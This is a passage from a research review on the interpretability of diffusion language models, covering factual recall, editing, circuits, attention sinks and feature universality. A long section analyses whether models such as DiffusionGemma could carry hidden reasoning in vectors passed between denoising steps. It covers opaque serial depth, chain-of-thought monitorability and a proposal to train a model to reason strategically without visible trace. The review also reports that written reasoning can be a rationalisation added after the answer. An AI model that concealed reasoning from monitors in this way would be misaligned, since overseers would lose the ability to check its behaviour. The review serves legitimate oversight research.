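Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, examined what the early MLPs read. They corrupted prompts by masking the subject and restored activations at all of its tokens, usually over several layers together. On LLaDA, with 1 meaning full recovery of the answer's probability, they found:

| Restored at the subject | Share recovered |
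|---|---|
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.238 |
| MLP in layer 0 | −0.015 |
| MLPs in layers 1–8 | 0.781 |
| Attention in layer 0 and MLPs in layers 1–8 | 0.943 |
| Everything in layers 0–8 | 0.936 |

No single MLP recovered more than about 0.03, so patching one MLP at a time would have missed almost all of the lookup.

Guo and colleagues then restricted what the subject tokens could attend to in layer 0. The layer kept 84% of its effect when these tokens could attend only to the words that express the relation, such as "plays for". It kept 21% when they could attend only to one another, and none when they could attend only to the blanks. The estimates are rough, with a standard error of about 19 points on the 84%, but the ordering is clear. Layer 0 copies the wording of the relation into the subject's position, and the MLPs use the combined subject and relation to look up the fact.

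The same location therefore holds different information in the diffusion and autoregressive models. In an autoregressive model, the causal mask prevents the subject's tokens from attending to a relation that comes after them. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports that the relation takes effect later, by changing which attention heads read from the last subject token. In LLaDA, the representation at the subject's position already combines the person with the question about that person.

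Guo and colleagues also gave LLaDA the object and masked the subject, across 156 facts. The roles reversed, with the object's position taking over the early role. Dream showed the same overall pattern on 432 facts, although its early attention effect extended over layers 0 to 5.

LLaDA also had a second peak at the subject tokens, in layers 18 to 25. Restoring the early layers recovered 0.946 on 550 facts, but only 0.019 if the experimenters kept the late layers corrupted. Restoring the late layers worked even with the early ones corrupted. Guo and colleagues infer that the late layers carry a fact that the early layers have already retrieved. Keeping the late layers corrupted is weak evidence for this on its own, since corrupting any later part of the route would block information from the earlier parts. Restoring only the MLPs is more informative, because the early ones recovered 0.917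 and the late ones 0.207. On 194 facts, the information moved from the subject to the answer position at about layers 25 to 28.

### Patching along the trajectory

Both of these studies examined one pass over a blank answer. Yao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TimeROME-DLM*, let the model generate and patched the subject's activations at one layer and one denoising step. For a patch at layer l and step k, they measured

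effect(l, k, k′) = log p(answer at step k′, patched run) − log p(answer at step k′, corrupted run)

at every later step k′, and gave less weight to more distant steps. They added noise to the subject at every step and let each run choose its own tokens.

On LLaDA, patching had the strongest effect in the residual stream at layers 8 to 19, during step 1 or 2 of a run with steps numbered 0 to 7. Patching MLPs or attention blocks separately had much smaller effects. These results are averages over only eight facts from a set of invented biographies.

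Because the measure covers only later steps, it detects a patch only if the patch changes a token or the order in which tokens are filled in. In the toy example, the weak patch would score zero. The concentration in early steps may therefore reflect when the model commits to the words that determine its answer, rather than when it looks up the fact.

Yao and colleagues used the result to make a model forget 40 of the invented facts by adding a correction to the residual stream at layer 19. The correction lowered the log-probability of the unwanted answers by 83 nats when applied at every step, but by only 32 when applied just at step 2, so the trace did not identify a single step where intervening is enough. The edit also suppressed facts that the model was supposed to keep. At the same setting, their log-probability fell from −34.8 to −89.1. At a gentler setting, it fell by 5.5 nats, compared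 with 6.3 for the unwanted facts.

### Do the localisations agree?

| | Park and Jo | Guo and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Noise on the subject | Masked subject | Noise on the subject at every step |
| Facts traced | 548 for LLaDA and 621 for Dream, in the matched comparison | 156 to 550, depending on the experiment | 8 |
| Denoising | One pass | One pass | Eight steps |
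| Main site in LLaDA | Early to middle MLPs, last subject token | Layer-0 attention and MLPs 1–8, subject tokens | Residual stream, layers 8–19, steps 1–2 |

The first two agree on the early MLPs at the subject. Yao and colleagues' experiment can't establish their claim that this site disappears in diffusion models, because they patched only subject tokens and had no other position for comparison. They also patched one layer at a time, which would hide a lookup spread over eight MLPs. Park and Jo restored ten layers together for that reason.

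The residual stream result fits the other two studies well. Guo and colleagues found that restoring LLaDA's residual stream at the subject recovered 0.7 to 0.9 of the answer's probability at most layers up to about layer 24. A patch at layers 8 to 19 would therefore work even if the MLPs had finished the lookup by layer 8. Most likely, the early MLPs retrieve the fact and the residual stream carries it to later layers. Almost no one has tested how this process changes as the model fills in the answer.

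Guo and colleagues' recovery of 0.943 doesn't contradict LLaDA's peak of 14% to 49% in Park and Jo's matched comparison. The two effect sizes aren't comparable, because Guo and colleagues restored every subject token across nine layers.

### Edits that fail on half-written answers

Editing also tests these accounts. Park and Jo adapted MEMIT, which extends rank-one editing to several MLP layers and many facts, by tuning each edit on an answer made entirely of blanks. They then asked the models to generate the new answers, with 200 facts for each answer length. The table gives the percentage of edits that succeeded. For the corrected versions, they also tuned the edit on partly filled answers.

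| Tokens in the answer | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 100 | 92 | – | 97 | – |
| 2 | 95 | 99 | 60 | 87 | 88 | 99 |
| 3 | 92 | 97 | 33 | 76 | 47 | 90 |
| 4 | 89 | 95 | 27 | 73 | 34 | 80 |

Editing at the right site is therefore not enough. A three-token answer passes through three states, with no tokens, one token and two tokens filled in, and the first version of the edit covered only the first state. To test whether this was the problem, Park and Jo took edited three-token answers that LLaDA predicted correctly when all three tokens were blank, and filled in the correct first token. In 35.1% of cases, at least one of the other two predictions then became wrong. Since the inserted token was correct, an earlier mistake by the model can't explain the failure. Yao and colleagues report that MEMIT had little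 effect on LLaDA, and the length of the answers is one possible reason.

Guo and colleagues looked at a different failure. If the lookup depends on how the relation is worded, an edit fitted to one sentence should work poorly on a paraphrase and fail on the reverse question, which starts from the object. They therefore tuned edits on several versions of the sentence with parts of the relation masked, and added separate edits for the reverse direction.

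| Edit | LLaDA, reverse questions | Dream, reverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Forward only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Both directions, relation visible | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Both directions, relation partly masked | 63.2% | 83.6% |

The forward edit had no effect on reverse questions, although a diffusion model can attend in both directions. On a separate set of facts, masking parts of the relation raised accuracy on paraphrases from 53.7% to 67.9% in LLaDA and from 72.1% to 99.2% in Dream.

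These scores only require the new answer to outrank the old one, which is easier than generating it. When LLaDA answered paraphrased questions freely with the same method, it gave at least partly correct answers to only 25.5% of 2,272 questions it had previously got wrong. Adding Park and Jo's partly filled answers to the method raised the average score on these questions from 0.187 to 0.352, counting a fully correct answer as 1 and a partly correct one as 0.5. The two corrections therefore seem to address separate problems.

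### A circuit that copies in both directions

The factual studies identify broad regions of large models, while Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, traced a circuit head by head in much smaller ones. They trained attention-only transformers with one to three layers, in matched autoregressive and diffusion versions. Each test text was a sequence of 256 random tokens repeated once. They masked some tokens in one copy, so the model had to find them in the other. The induction score is the increase in the correct token's log-probability compared with a text without repetition.

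One-layer models scored close to zero. The two-layer diffusion models scored 4.13 nats when the intact copy came first and 4.07 when it came second. An autoregressive model couldn't use an intact copy that came second, because its causal mask blocks attention to later tokens.

Suppose one copy contains X A Y and the other X _ Y. An autoregressive induction head searches for an earlier match to the current token, which it can see. A blank can't guide the search in this way, because every masked position has the same embedding. The diffusion model solves the problem in two stages:

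- In layer 0, a previous-token head records the left neighbour, X, and a next-token head records the right neighbour, Y. They do this at the blank and also at A.
- In layer 1, induction heads match the neighbours recorded at the two positions, attend from the blank to A and raise the score of A.

Catruna and Radoi removed layer normalisation from six diffusion models so that contributions would add up exactly. In each model, they then replaced the output of one layer-0 head at a time with that head's average output on texts without repetition.

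| Model | Intact score | Drop without previous-token head | Drop without next-token head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, run A | 3.59 | 2.10 | 2.11 |
| Two layers, run B | 3.54 | 2.07 | 1.62 |
| Two layers, run C | 3.88 | 2.47 | 1.88 |
| Three layers, run A | 4.73 | 3.02 | 3.30 |
| Three layers, run B | 4.67 | 3.30 | 2.57 |
| Three layers, run C | 4.51 | 3.00 | 2.16 |

In some runs, the drops from removing the previous-token head and the next-token head separately add up to more than the intact score, because both heads supply the same copying step. To separate them, Catruna and Radoi wrote prompts in which the left neighbour pointed to one answer and the right neighbour to another. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards the right neighbour's answer, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards the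 left neighbour's.

Besides the two neighbours, the circuit uses the tokens two places away. Weaker heads record these, and removing one such head reduced performance by 0.4 to 0.7 nats. The diffusion model is no better than the autoregressive model at one-sided copying. With only the left context near the blank visible, the two-layer diffusion model scored 2.23, compared with 3.46 for the autoregressive model. It outscored the autoregressive model only when both sides were visible, with a score of 4.39.

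This causal evidence is more precise than any for facts in LLaDA, but it comes from tiny models that have no MLPs and work on random tokens. Catruna and Radoi also trained each model from scratch, whereas *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) concerns circuits in autoregressive models that were converted to diffusion models.

After layer 0, a linear probe at a single position could estimate what fraction of the whole text was masked, explaining 82% to 91% of the variance. Patching the probe's direction from a heavily masked text into a lightly masked one made the prediction less certain, closing about 40% of the gap between the two on average. If LLaDA has a similar estimate, masking the subject of a short prompt would change that estimate as well as remove the subject. Masking the same number of tokens in both runs would control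 for this.

### Attention sinks that move

In an autoregressive transformer, the first token is usually an attention sink throughout generation, meaning that it receives attention not needed elsewhere. Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, also found sinks in LLaDA, Dream and the multimodal model MMaDA, but many of them moved or vanished between denoising steps. LLaDA's sinks often fell on masks, whitespace and punctuation. Dream's tended to start at the rightmost mask and shift left, while MMaDA's mostly stayed in place. *DAWN* (2026) also reports sinks that move between steps in LLaDA. In *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the average position of the sinks varied orders of magnitude more over a run in LLaDA and Dream than in two autoregressive models.

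Rulli and colleagues tested whether the models need these sinks by blocking attention to the strongest ones. On school maths problems, the percentage solved was:

| Sinks blocked | Dream | LLaDA | MMaDA | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 76 | 54 | 85 |
| 1 | 79 | 75 | 53 | 2 |
| 5 | 78 | 73 | 54 | 2 |
| 10 | 75 | 55 | 37 | 1 |

Blocking one attention sink almost disabled Llama but lowered the diffusion models' scores by only one to three points. Blocking ten seriously impaired LLaDA and MMaDA.

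The procedure used the previous step's attention to choose which positions to block, so it could miss a sink that had just moved. This can't fully explain the robustness, because MMaDA was also robust and its sinks mostly stayed in place. Rulli and colleagues suggest that two-way attention provides other routes for information, and that predictions at positions affected by the missing sink become less confident, so those positions remain blank until a later step. They did not test either idea separately.

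Sinks also contribute less than their attention weights suggest. In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the value vectors attention copies from each position in LLaDA had an average length of 2.36 at sinks and 7.60 elsewhere. A head that gives 60% of its attention to a typical sink and 20% to an ordinary token therefore receives contributions of about the same size from each (1.4 and 1.5). An attention map that ignores the value vectors exaggerates the sink's role, and a map from one step may show the sink at a position it soon leaves.

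Diffusion models may still benefit from a token that absorbs spare attention. Zhang and colleagues trained models with an extra token that every position could attend to but that could attend only to itself. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, from 35.2% to 48.9%. With 1.5 billion parameters, the gain was smaller, from 59.5% to 61.3%, and scores on two of the eight benchmarks fell slightly.

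## Can a diffusion model reason out of sight between denoising steps?

LLaDA and Dream pass only tokens from one denoising step to the next. DiffusionGemma, an open-weight model that Google DeepMind released in 2026, also passes a vector for every position. Those vectors could carry reasoning that never appears as text. This matters because people who oversee language models rely heavily on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

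### DiffusionGemma's loop

Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by retraining Gemma 4 26B A4B, an autoregressive model with 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active for each token. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the model writes text in blocks of 256 tokens, called canvases, and refines each one for at most 48 denoising steps, and about 12 on average. It then freezes the canvas, adds it to the context and starts the next. Positions within a canvas can attend to one another and to the prompt and earlier canvases, which the model encodes with causal attention.

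The noise is made of random tokens instead of masks. At each step, the model computes a probability distribution over its vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens for every position and draws a candidate token from it. The sampler accepts candidates in order of rising entropy, starting where the prediction is most certain, and stops once the accepted entropies add up to more than 0.1. With entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.9, it accepts the first four, because the total is 0.09 before the fourth and 0.29 before the fifth. It fills the remaining positions with new random tokens. The sampler repeats the selection from scratch at every step, so a position can lose a token it held earlier.

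A position that receives a random token doesn't lose the model's prediction, because the next step also gets a self-conditioning vector:

s_i = softmax(ℓ_i / τ) · W_E.

Here ℓ_i is the logits at position i, τ is a temperature that falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over the run, and W_E is the embedding matrix. The result is an average of all token embeddings, weighted by probability. A small feed-forward network transforms this average, and the model adds the output to the embedding of whatever token is on the canvas.

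Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, with "Paris" at (1, 0) and "Rome" at (0, 1). If the model gives Paris 70% and Rome 30%, the weighted average of their embeddings is (0.7, 0.3), and the next step receives that vector even if the canvas now has "teapot" in that position. Different probabilities can produce the same vector. If "Milan" were at (0.5, 0.5), then 40% Paris and 60% Milan would also give (0.7, 0.3). An observer who runs the model can avoid this ambiguity by reading the probabilities before the model multiplies them by the embeddings. But there are 262,000 probabilities at each position, and the model could encode something in the small ones.

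Only tokens pass from one canvas to the next, because the self-conditioning vectors start at zero on each new canvas. Hidden reasoning therefore has to finish within a single canvas or leave a trace in that canvas's text.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed a measure of how much step-by-step reasoning a model could do without showing it, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat the computation as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each, and mark the states that people can read. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through a readable state, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Only operations that have to wait for one another add depth. Adding eight numbers has a depth of three, because the circuit can add them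 in pairs, add the four sums in pairs, and then add the remaining two.

In an autoregressive transformer, each written token is readable, so the depth is that of a single pass however long the text becomes. A diffusion model is no different if people can read everything that passes between its steps. If they can't, the longest path runs through every step, and the depth grows in proportion to

T · L · (log N + log D + log C),

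where T is the number of denoising steps, L the number of layers, N the length of the context, D the width of the activations and C the size of the canvas. Readable states reduce T to 1.

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated upper bounds for contexts of 256,000 tokens:

| Model | Steps counted | Opaque serial depth, at most | Relative to Gemma 4 |
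|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 1 | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors readable | 1 | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors unreadable | 48 | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row is a worst case. With early stopping, the model usually takes 12 to 16 steps, which reduces the figure to about a third, or nine to ten times Gemma's. The bounds are also loose. The software that computes them counts a sorting operation that mixture-of-experts models need only for efficiency. This probably helps explain why the larger Gemma 4 31B has a bound of just 13,750.

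Mamba's recurrence adds less serial depth than that of a conventional recurrent network, where each token adds an operation that must wait for the previous one, so depth grows with the length of the text. Mamba's recurrence is linear in its state, so a circuit can combine the updates in pairs, as in the sum of eight numbers. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) therefore expect only a moderate increase in depth for Mamba and a somewhat larger one for DeltaNet layers, even when the model runs as a recurrence in practice.

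Depth measures a model's capacity for computation, and a model may leave most of that capacity unused. The large gap between 1.1 and 28.6 depends entirely on whether people can read DiffusionGemma's vectors.

### Can the vectors be reduced to words?

Engels and colleagues tested how much of each distribution the model needs. They kept either the k most probable tokens at a position or every token above a probability p, spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, and computed the self-conditioning vector from the result. For example, if "Paris" has 60%, "Rome" has 30%, and thousands of other tokens share the last 10% unevenly, a threshold of 3% leaves Paris and Rome unchanged and gives every other token about 0.00004%. This removes any message encoded in the differences between those other tokens' probabilities.

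On coding, maths and science benchmarks, the model did as well with only the top eight tokens, or with only the tokens above 3% probability, as with the full distribution. At most 33 tokens can exceed 3% at once, and usually far fewer do. Stricter cutoffs tended to lower the scores.

Follow-up experiments from August 2026 explain the losses differently. When the experimenters truncated the distributions, the model often repeated one token endlessly and never reached an answer. They then made the sampler gentler, with 96 steps instead of 48, higher temperatures and an entropy limit of 0.02 instead of 0.1. The model then largely kept its accuracy, even when only the most probable token remained at each position. The follow-up describes the original result as a significant drop in performance, whereas Engels and colleagues emphasise that performance doesn't drop at eight tokens. Both descriptions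 can be right if the follow-up is referring to stricter truncation.

The repetition account is plausible, since the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes the same kind of loop in an earlier checkpoint limited to 48 steps, and occasionally in the released model. But the gentler sampler also gives the model twice as many steps and accepts fewer tokens in each. The extra steps may let the model compute through readable tokens what it would otherwise have carried in the less likely candidates. The result therefore shows that the model can manage without those candidates under the gentler settings, but not that it doesn't use them under the default ones.

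Reducing a vector to a few tokens doesn't make it readable if the tokens make no sense. Engels and colleagues therefore ran the model on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and compared the candidates at each step with the finished text. They counted a candidate as explained if it matched the final token at its own position or at one of the ten positions on either side, or if it was among the 50 nearest neighbours of such a token in an embedding matrix. More than 85% of the candidates above 3% were explained, even in the first steps. The top eight candidates were explained less often, especially late in the run, when the model is nearly certain of one token and the other seven are mostly noise.

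Most of what passes between steps therefore seems to be guesses about the text. But the matching rule is loose, so common words and punctuation will often match something within ten positions by chance. The unexplained candidates are also where one would look for hidden reasoning, and Engels and colleagues don't claim to have ruled it out.

Sheffield and colleagues count DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model regardless of such results, because they want a rule that developers can apply before training. Their rule treats a state as readable only if pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, the set of possible outputs hasn't grown since, and the model doesn't later use the outputs as a different kind of data. LLaDA and Dream pass because their steps exchange only tokens, while a weighted mixture of embeddings fails. They also doubt that reading activations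 can fully replace chain of thought, and expect this method to become less effective as models grow.

The disagreement is partly about what the depth figure is for. The rule would give DiffusionGemma the same depth even if truncation never changed an answer. The experimental results would be different in that case, but they apply to one trained model, and further training could make them obsolete.

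### What happens on an unfinished canvas

We can know the candidates at each step without knowing how the model gets from one set to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this point about readable states in general, which are snapshots and don't explain the algorithm. In ordinary chain of thought, the snapshots often explain the reasoning because the model imitates people who write out their steps in order. On a DiffusionGemma canvas, however, every prediction can change at every step, and later words can influence earlier ones.

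Answer length is one of the things determined early in denoising. When Engels and colleagues asked for two sentences on photosynthesis, the model assigned almost all probability to padding at every position beyond 55 after just one step. The finished answer had 50 tokens. If p_i is the probability that position i is padding, the expected length is the sum of 1 − p_i over the canvas. Padding probabilities of 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 1, for instance, give an expected length of 1 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0 = 2.1 tokens. Across requests for different numbers of sentences, this estimate was close to the final length after the first step and almost exact two steps later.

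The model can also revise an answer after working out the reasoning for it. Engels and colleagues asked it how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning after it. At step 3, the model was split about equally between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, and the most likely two-digit answer was 12. At step 4, the answer was 9. Over the next three steps the model filled in the reasoning, and the answer became 8, which is correct if 400 itself doesn't count. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes a similar case, in which the answer to an arithmetic problem changed from −1 to −15 to the correct −25. The autoregressive Gemma 4 wrote −1 first and could only add a correction at the end.

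The split at step 3 is an example of what Engels and colleagues call sequence smearing. A two-digit answer takes one more token, which moves all the words after it one place to the right, so the canvas briefly contains both versions of the sentence. Single words can smear too. While writing a function to check brackets, the model spread the probability of the word "bracket" over much of the description before settling on its position. An observer who reads only the top token at each position may therefore see a jumble of two sentences.

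In the most important example for oversight, Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence similar to Fibonacci's and replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". In the ordinary Fibonacci sequence, this would turn 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 into 1, 2, Gold, 5, 8, although computing the 5 requires the 3. The model sometimes solved the task by writing the 3, using it to work out later terms and then replacing it with "Gold". The number it used is therefore missing from the finished text but visible in the saved canvases.

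Such revisions sometimes fail because an answer and the words around it can become too certain to change before the model finishes reasoning. Engels and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate what the model can do, and they do not establish how often it does so.

### Computing with unlikely candidates

In all these cases, the intermediate step was among the model's leading guesses at some point. The August follow-up tested whether the model also computes with candidates that never lead. The prompt told the model to pick a letter and write the letter three places later in the alphabet, and the model usually wrote G and J. During denoising, the experimenters added some probability to H at the first position, but not enough to overtake G. One step later, the second position switched from J to K, the letter three places after H.

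The experimenters then added several letters at once. The probabilities of all the matching answers rose together more often than chance would predict, so the model can work on several candidates in parallel. A linear operation would produce this effect automatically. If the model shifts letters by applying one fixed rotation to their embeddings, a mixture of 60% G and 40% H becomes a mixture of 60% J and 40% K. Consistent with this explanation, they found no significant effect when the task was to multiply a letter's position or take an absolute value, neither of which is a simple shift.

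Injecting a candidate shows what the model can do with the distribution, but not what it does on its own. In the follow-up, the experimenters tested its unaided behavior by asking for a palindrome made of whole words. The canvas first read "All leaves fall when leaves fall all", while the probability of "All for one and one for all" grew from almost zero until that phrase took over. When the experimenters kept removing the second phrase's probability from an early step onwards, it never took over, so the initially low-probability candidate was a cause of the final answer and not just an early sign of it.

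Engels and colleagues had looked for two sequences with different meanings on one canvas and found no convincing example, but the palindrome seems to be one. It also limits what top-token truncation can establish, because average accuracy can stay the same even when the runner-up token decides the outcome in a few cases. Still, the hidden part was an ordinary phrase that anyone could have read in the probabilities, and the follow-up found no sign of complex reasoning in a form that people couldn't read.

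### Order of writing and order of reasoning

If the model can settle its answer before it writes the reasoning, the written reasoning may not have affected the answer. The follow-up tested this by replacing some of the reasoning positions with random tokens, keeping them there at every step, and checking whether the answer changed. The problems ranged from trick questions to long chains of calculation. Answers to harder problems changed more often, and the model also settled them later.

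On problems where the damage made little difference, the model reached high confidence in the answer before the reasoning, while the order was reversed on problems where the damage mattered. So for easy questions, the written explanation can be a rationalisation that the model adds once it has the answer. Random tokens are a less artificial test for DiffusionGemma than for most language models because it was trained on canvases full of them.

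*Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) measured the order of writing more broadly, recording when the sampler first accepted each token in 600 texts from six kinds of task. Its main statistic, Kendall's τ_b, compares pairs of tokens. It is 1 if the left-hand token is always accepted first and 0 if position makes no difference.

| Task | Left-to-right order (τ_b) | Tokens accepted per step | Pairs accepted in the same step |
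|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.51 | 25.5 | 28% |
| Completing code | 0.43 | 23.0 | 49% |
| Code from a description | 0.60 | 19.8 | 19% |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 | 5.8 | 50% |
| Open-ended writing | 0.50 | 12.6 | 11% |
| JSON, a structured data format | −0.04 | 8.5 | 72% |

For comparison, a model that filled in blocks of 16 tokens strictly from left to right would score 0.94 to 0.96 on the maths, code and open-ended tasks. DiffusionGemma follows left-to-right order only loosely on these tasks, and shows no such tendency on JSON. The order of words in the finished text is therefore only a rough guide to the order in which the model settled on them.

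These figures describe first acceptance, which isn't always final. Positions lost an accepted token 4,524 times, in 380 of the 600 texts. The order was similar in the other 220. A position that loses its token gets a random one. Asaria and colleagues call this a return to the mask, although DiffusionGemma has no masks.

They also tested whether the model's certainty when it accepts tokens could warn of mistakes. Lower entropy predicted correct answers in school maths (area under the curve 0.75) but not on factual questions (0.47, close to chance). A monitor that relied on early, confident commitments would therefore work better on some subjects than on others.

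### Can a monitor still follow the text?

This would matter less if the finished text still contained the information an overseer needs. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can work out specified facts about a model's behaviour from its reasoning and answer. Engels and colleagues compared the monitorability of DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 on public tests that Guan and colleagues released in 2025. In some tests, a hint or a user's opinion in the prompt changes the model's answer, and the monitor has to detect that influence. In others, the problem requires a particular theorem, and the monitor looks for evidence that the model used it.

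The two models were about equally monitorable. DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought, which normally makes a model harder to monitor, so length doesn't explain its good result. But only six of the twelve datasets allowed a comparison. In five of the others, at least one model didn't react enough to the hint or opinion. In the twelfth, which tests whether a model lies about completing an impossible task, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved, so there was no misbehavior for the monitor to detect.

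A bigger limitation is that the answers ran over many canvases. DiffusionGemma averages 5,647 tokens on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*. That is about 22 canvases of 256 tokens each. The model is autoregressive from one canvas to the next and carries only written tokens forward, so the tests largely measure how well a monitor can follow the part of the process that resembles an ordinary model. Reasoning within one canvas could be much harder to follow, and Engels and colleagues list tests that fit into 256 tokens as an open problem. Testing within a single canvas would matter more if canvases were larger.

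The tests also don't include a model with an incentive to hide anything. Engels and colleagues propose training a version of DiffusionGemma to reason strategically during denoising without leaving any sign of it in the final text. They warn that heavy training for correct outcomes could make the vectors less readable. A monitor that could read the top candidates at every step might catch more than one limited to the finished text, but it would have a much longer transcript to check.

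### Continuous diffusion and reasoning in vectors

In a continuous diffusion model, the canvas itself consists of vectors. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes Sigma, a family of NVIDIA models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Sigma represents each token with only 16 numbers and writes in blocks of 32 tokens. Each block starts as random noise, which the model gradually removes, and tokens appear only at the end.

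Even so, Sigma predicts a distribution over the vocabulary at every step. Multiplying it by the embedding matrix gives a predicted clean embedding ê, much like DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vector. If the current state is z, the deterministic version of the sampler computes the next one as

z′ = (σ′/σ) z + (α′ − α σ′/σ) ê,

where α and σ are the current strengths of signal and noise, and α′ and σ′ are the next ones. If the signal rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while the noise falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the new state is 0.75 times the old state plus 0.35 times the prediction.

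The state therefore equals some share of the starting noise plus a weighted sum of the predictions so far. Everything the model adds comes from a distribution over words, which an observer could record and truncate as in DiffusionGemma. The outcome might differ from DiffusionGemma's because Sigma fits 131,072 tokens into 16 dimensions and learns their arrangement during training, so small differences in probability could have more influence. Sheffield and colleagues classify continuous diffusion as high-depth because noisy embeddings aren't text. However, the formula suggests that the best evidence on whether people can follow a Sigma block would come from its predictions rather than its noisy vectors.

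Models that reason directly in vectors lack this link to the vocabulary. COCONUT, an experimental design from Meta, feeds the final hidden state back in as the next input without first converting it into probabilities. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that 1,000 such steps would multiply the opaque serial depth of a single pass by 1,000. CODI learns to compress a written chain of thought into a few vectors. Engels and colleagues cite earlier studies that used the logit lens to read intermediate steps in such models, and that changed the output as expected by patching the vectors.

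Those results are encouraging, but they depend on what the model happened to learn. DiffusionGemma must convert its predictions to word probabilities before passing them on, whereas COCONUT's design doesn't keep hidden states close to the embedding of any word. A lens returns top tokens for any such state, whether or not they capture its content. Researchers could check by rebuilding each vector from those tokens alone and letting the model continue. If accuracy fell, and a less drastic version of the rebuilding didn't restore it, the vectors would probably contain information the tokens don't capture.

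## Are the same features and circuits found whatever the architecture?

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, that networks trained on similar data converge on similar features and circuits. If this is true across architectures, researchers can use a circuit from GPT-2 as a guide to what to look for in Mamba or LLaDA, instead of starting again with each new design.

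Barez and colleagues separate a weak form of the hypothesis, in which similar features and circuits recur, from a strong form, in which the representations themselves converge on one shared format. Discussions of universality tend to run three claims together:

- Similar features: both models respond to the same properties of a text.
- Similar circuits: both models get from input to output by the same steps.
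- Reusable tools: a probe, steering vector or lens fitted to one model works on the other without refitting.

A tool built for one model can fail on another that has the same features, because the second model may represent them in different directions. Suppose one model represents sports as the direction (1, 0) and business as (0, 1), while another uses (0, −1) for sports and (1, 0) for business. Rotating the first model's space clockwise by 90 degrees aligns the two exactly. Without that rotation, a sports probe that reads the first coordinate would pick out business texts in the second model. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which compares transformers trained from different random seeds, argues that features are universal only up to such a rotation. It predicts that probes, SAEs and steering vectors will transfer once someone has corrected for the rotation, and that tools defined on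 the weights will transfer less well.

### Matching features in Pythia and Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers, with the 130-million-parameter Mamba, which has 24. Both models learned from the same collection of text and split it into the same tokens. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every layer of each model, ran both models on a million tokens of web text and recorded how strongly each feature fired on each token. For every Pythia feature i, they then searched all of Mamba's features for the best match:

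ρ_i = max_j corr(v_i, w_j),

where v_i and w_j are the two features' strengths over the million tokens. The comparison ignores the directions of the features, so a rotation between the models doesn't affect it. On a sample of four tokens, a Pythia feature with strengths 0, 4, 0, 2 correlates perfectly with a Mamba feature that has strengths 0, 2, 0, 1. With one that has strengths 0, 1, 0, 3, the correlation is only 0.49, although both features fire on the same two tokens.

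The best match averaged 0.74. For comparison, Wang and colleagues ran the same search on a second Pythia, trained from a different random seed, and got 0.76. Retraining the SAEs on the original Pythia gave 0.81. By this measure, changing the architecture reduces similarity only slightly more than changing the seed. Individual neurons in Pythia and Mamba, however, showed almost no similarity. Matching features also fell at similar relative depths, with a feature from Pythia's layer 4 most likely to match one around Mamba's layer 8. RWKV gave slightly lower scores and the same overall pattern.

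The average somewhat overstates the support for the hypothesis. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95, but Wang and colleagues found that such pairs mostly respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Any model that reads the same tokens has to represent which one it is reading, so these matches are weak evidence of shared computation. Features with more abstract themes usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Mamba also has twice as many layers as the second Pythia, and therefore twice as many candidate features, which makes a high best match more likely. The comparison with the second Pythia seed is still informative, because complex features score lower there too. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba scored nearly the same as the best match in the second Pythia.

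Comparing feature directions can give the opposite impression. Zhou and colleagues compared SAE features for sentiment, topic and formality in MDLM and SEDD, the two small diffusion models that differ only in their loss functions. For each attribute, they took the 50 most distinctive features and measured the cosine similarity between each MDLM feature's direction and that of its closest counterpart in SEDD. The average was about 0.08, and they conclude that a different loss produces unrelated features.

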